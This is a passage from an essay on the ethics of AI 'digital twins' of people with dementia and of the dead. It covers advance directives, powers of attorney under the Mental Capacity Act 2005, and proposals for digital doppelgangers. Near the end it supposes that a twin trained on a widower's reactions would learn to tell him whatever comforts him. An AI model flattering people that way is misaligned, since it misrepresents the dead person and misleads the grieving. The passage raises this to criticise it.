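In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska questions Dworkin's assumption that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. If Margo paints because she thinks it is worth doing, not merely because it feels pleasant, her present view may deserve respect as a judgement about her life. Walsh writes in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* that most philosophers prioritise the wishes a patient had at the onset of dementia, while clinical practice favours the patient's later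 wishes.

On Dworkin's view, a twin built before Margo's dementia should stop updating when she loses capacity, because new data would replace the version of her that has authority. But that authority comes from what she decided, so the twin could help doctors interpret an unclear sentence in her directive but couldn't make a decision she never made.

On Dresser's view, the same twin is a poor guide because it has no information about what Margo enjoys now. Her carers might use it to find out which songs she used to like, then watch how she reacts to them. Her family might also be swayed by the twin because it can produce arguments for refusing treatment in full sentences, while Margo may only be able to smile or push away a spoon.

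The predictors' errors also matter if there is no directive. The best resuscitation model was wrong about three times in ten. A prediction with that error rate is a weak reason to withhold life-saving treatment from someone who seems to be enjoying her life, because the decision can't be reversed.

### Directives and powers of attorney

The law in many countries lets people prepare for losing capacity in two ways. An advance directive records a decision, while a power of attorney for health appoints someone to decide. A directive can't cover what its author didn't foresee, whereas the appointed person can take new facts into account but may misjudge what the author would have wanted. In common-law countries, an ordinary power of attorney traditionally lapses when the person who granted it loses capacity, so people need a "durable" or "lasting" one.

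The force of these documents varies. Van Wijmen and colleagues explain that Dutch doctors must follow the wishes in a directive but can still decide that a treatment is futile. If an American patient hasn't appointed anyone to make decisions for them, most states tell doctors to turn to relatives in a fixed order, and the relative must decide as the patient would have, according to Shalowitz and colleagues.

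In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes a valid advance refusal of treatment binding if it applies to the situation. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed. A refusal is no longer valid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, and it doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that unforeseen circumstances would have affected the decision. A builder could apply both tests to a twin's stored instructions.

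An attorney under the Act must act in the person's best interests and consider their past and present wishes and feelings, so Margo's happiness would count. A health attorney must be an adult human, so a twin can't hold the role. It could at most give the attorney evidence about the person's past wishes, which the attorney would have to weigh against everything else.

### Twins of the dead

The dead don't change, so a twin of a dead person can't strictly become stale, but it can become dated. Suppose Ruth dies in 2026, and in 2040 a granddaughter she never met asks Ruth's twin whether to go to art school. A fixed twin can draw only on what Ruth said while she was alive, but one that develops could take in 14 years of family news and form new opinions in her name.

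Annoni and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Iglesias and colleagues for "digital doppelgangers", which would extend some aspects of a person's existence by maintaining their relationships after death. A twin that develops seems better suited to this aim, because the granddaughter can hardly have much of a relationship with a twin of her grandmother that never learns her name.

Battisti criticised the proposal in 2025. In the paper he wrote with Annoni and Marchegiani, he argues that anyone who thinks such a system might extend a person's own identity should stop calling it a twin, since a twin is only a likeness. If Ruth's twin is only a likeness, whatever it learns after 2026 is part of its own history, not hers. The granddaughter might still enjoy talking to it, but she shouldn't treat its new opinions as her grandmother's.

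Nobody could check those opinions either. In the earlier model of a slowly changing opinion, the variance of a twin's error grows by 0.1 each month if no new answers arrive. After ten years the added variance is 12, which is a standard deviation of about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. Most people's views return to a baseline, so the real error would often be smaller, but Ruth can never give a new answer to reduce it.

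If Ruth's twin kept developing after her death, it would also learn mainly from the people who miss her. Suppose her widower asks it whether she would mind if he remarried. If the developer trains the twin on his reactions, it will learn to give whichever answer comforts him, and Ruth can't correct it.

A better arrangement is to keep Ruth's record fixed and dated, let the twin read about new events, and label anything it writes about those events as a guess. The twin should have no power to act for her. A power of attorney ends at death, and her will governs her property. Ruth could settle the rest while she is alive, including whether she wants a twin and when her family should delete it.
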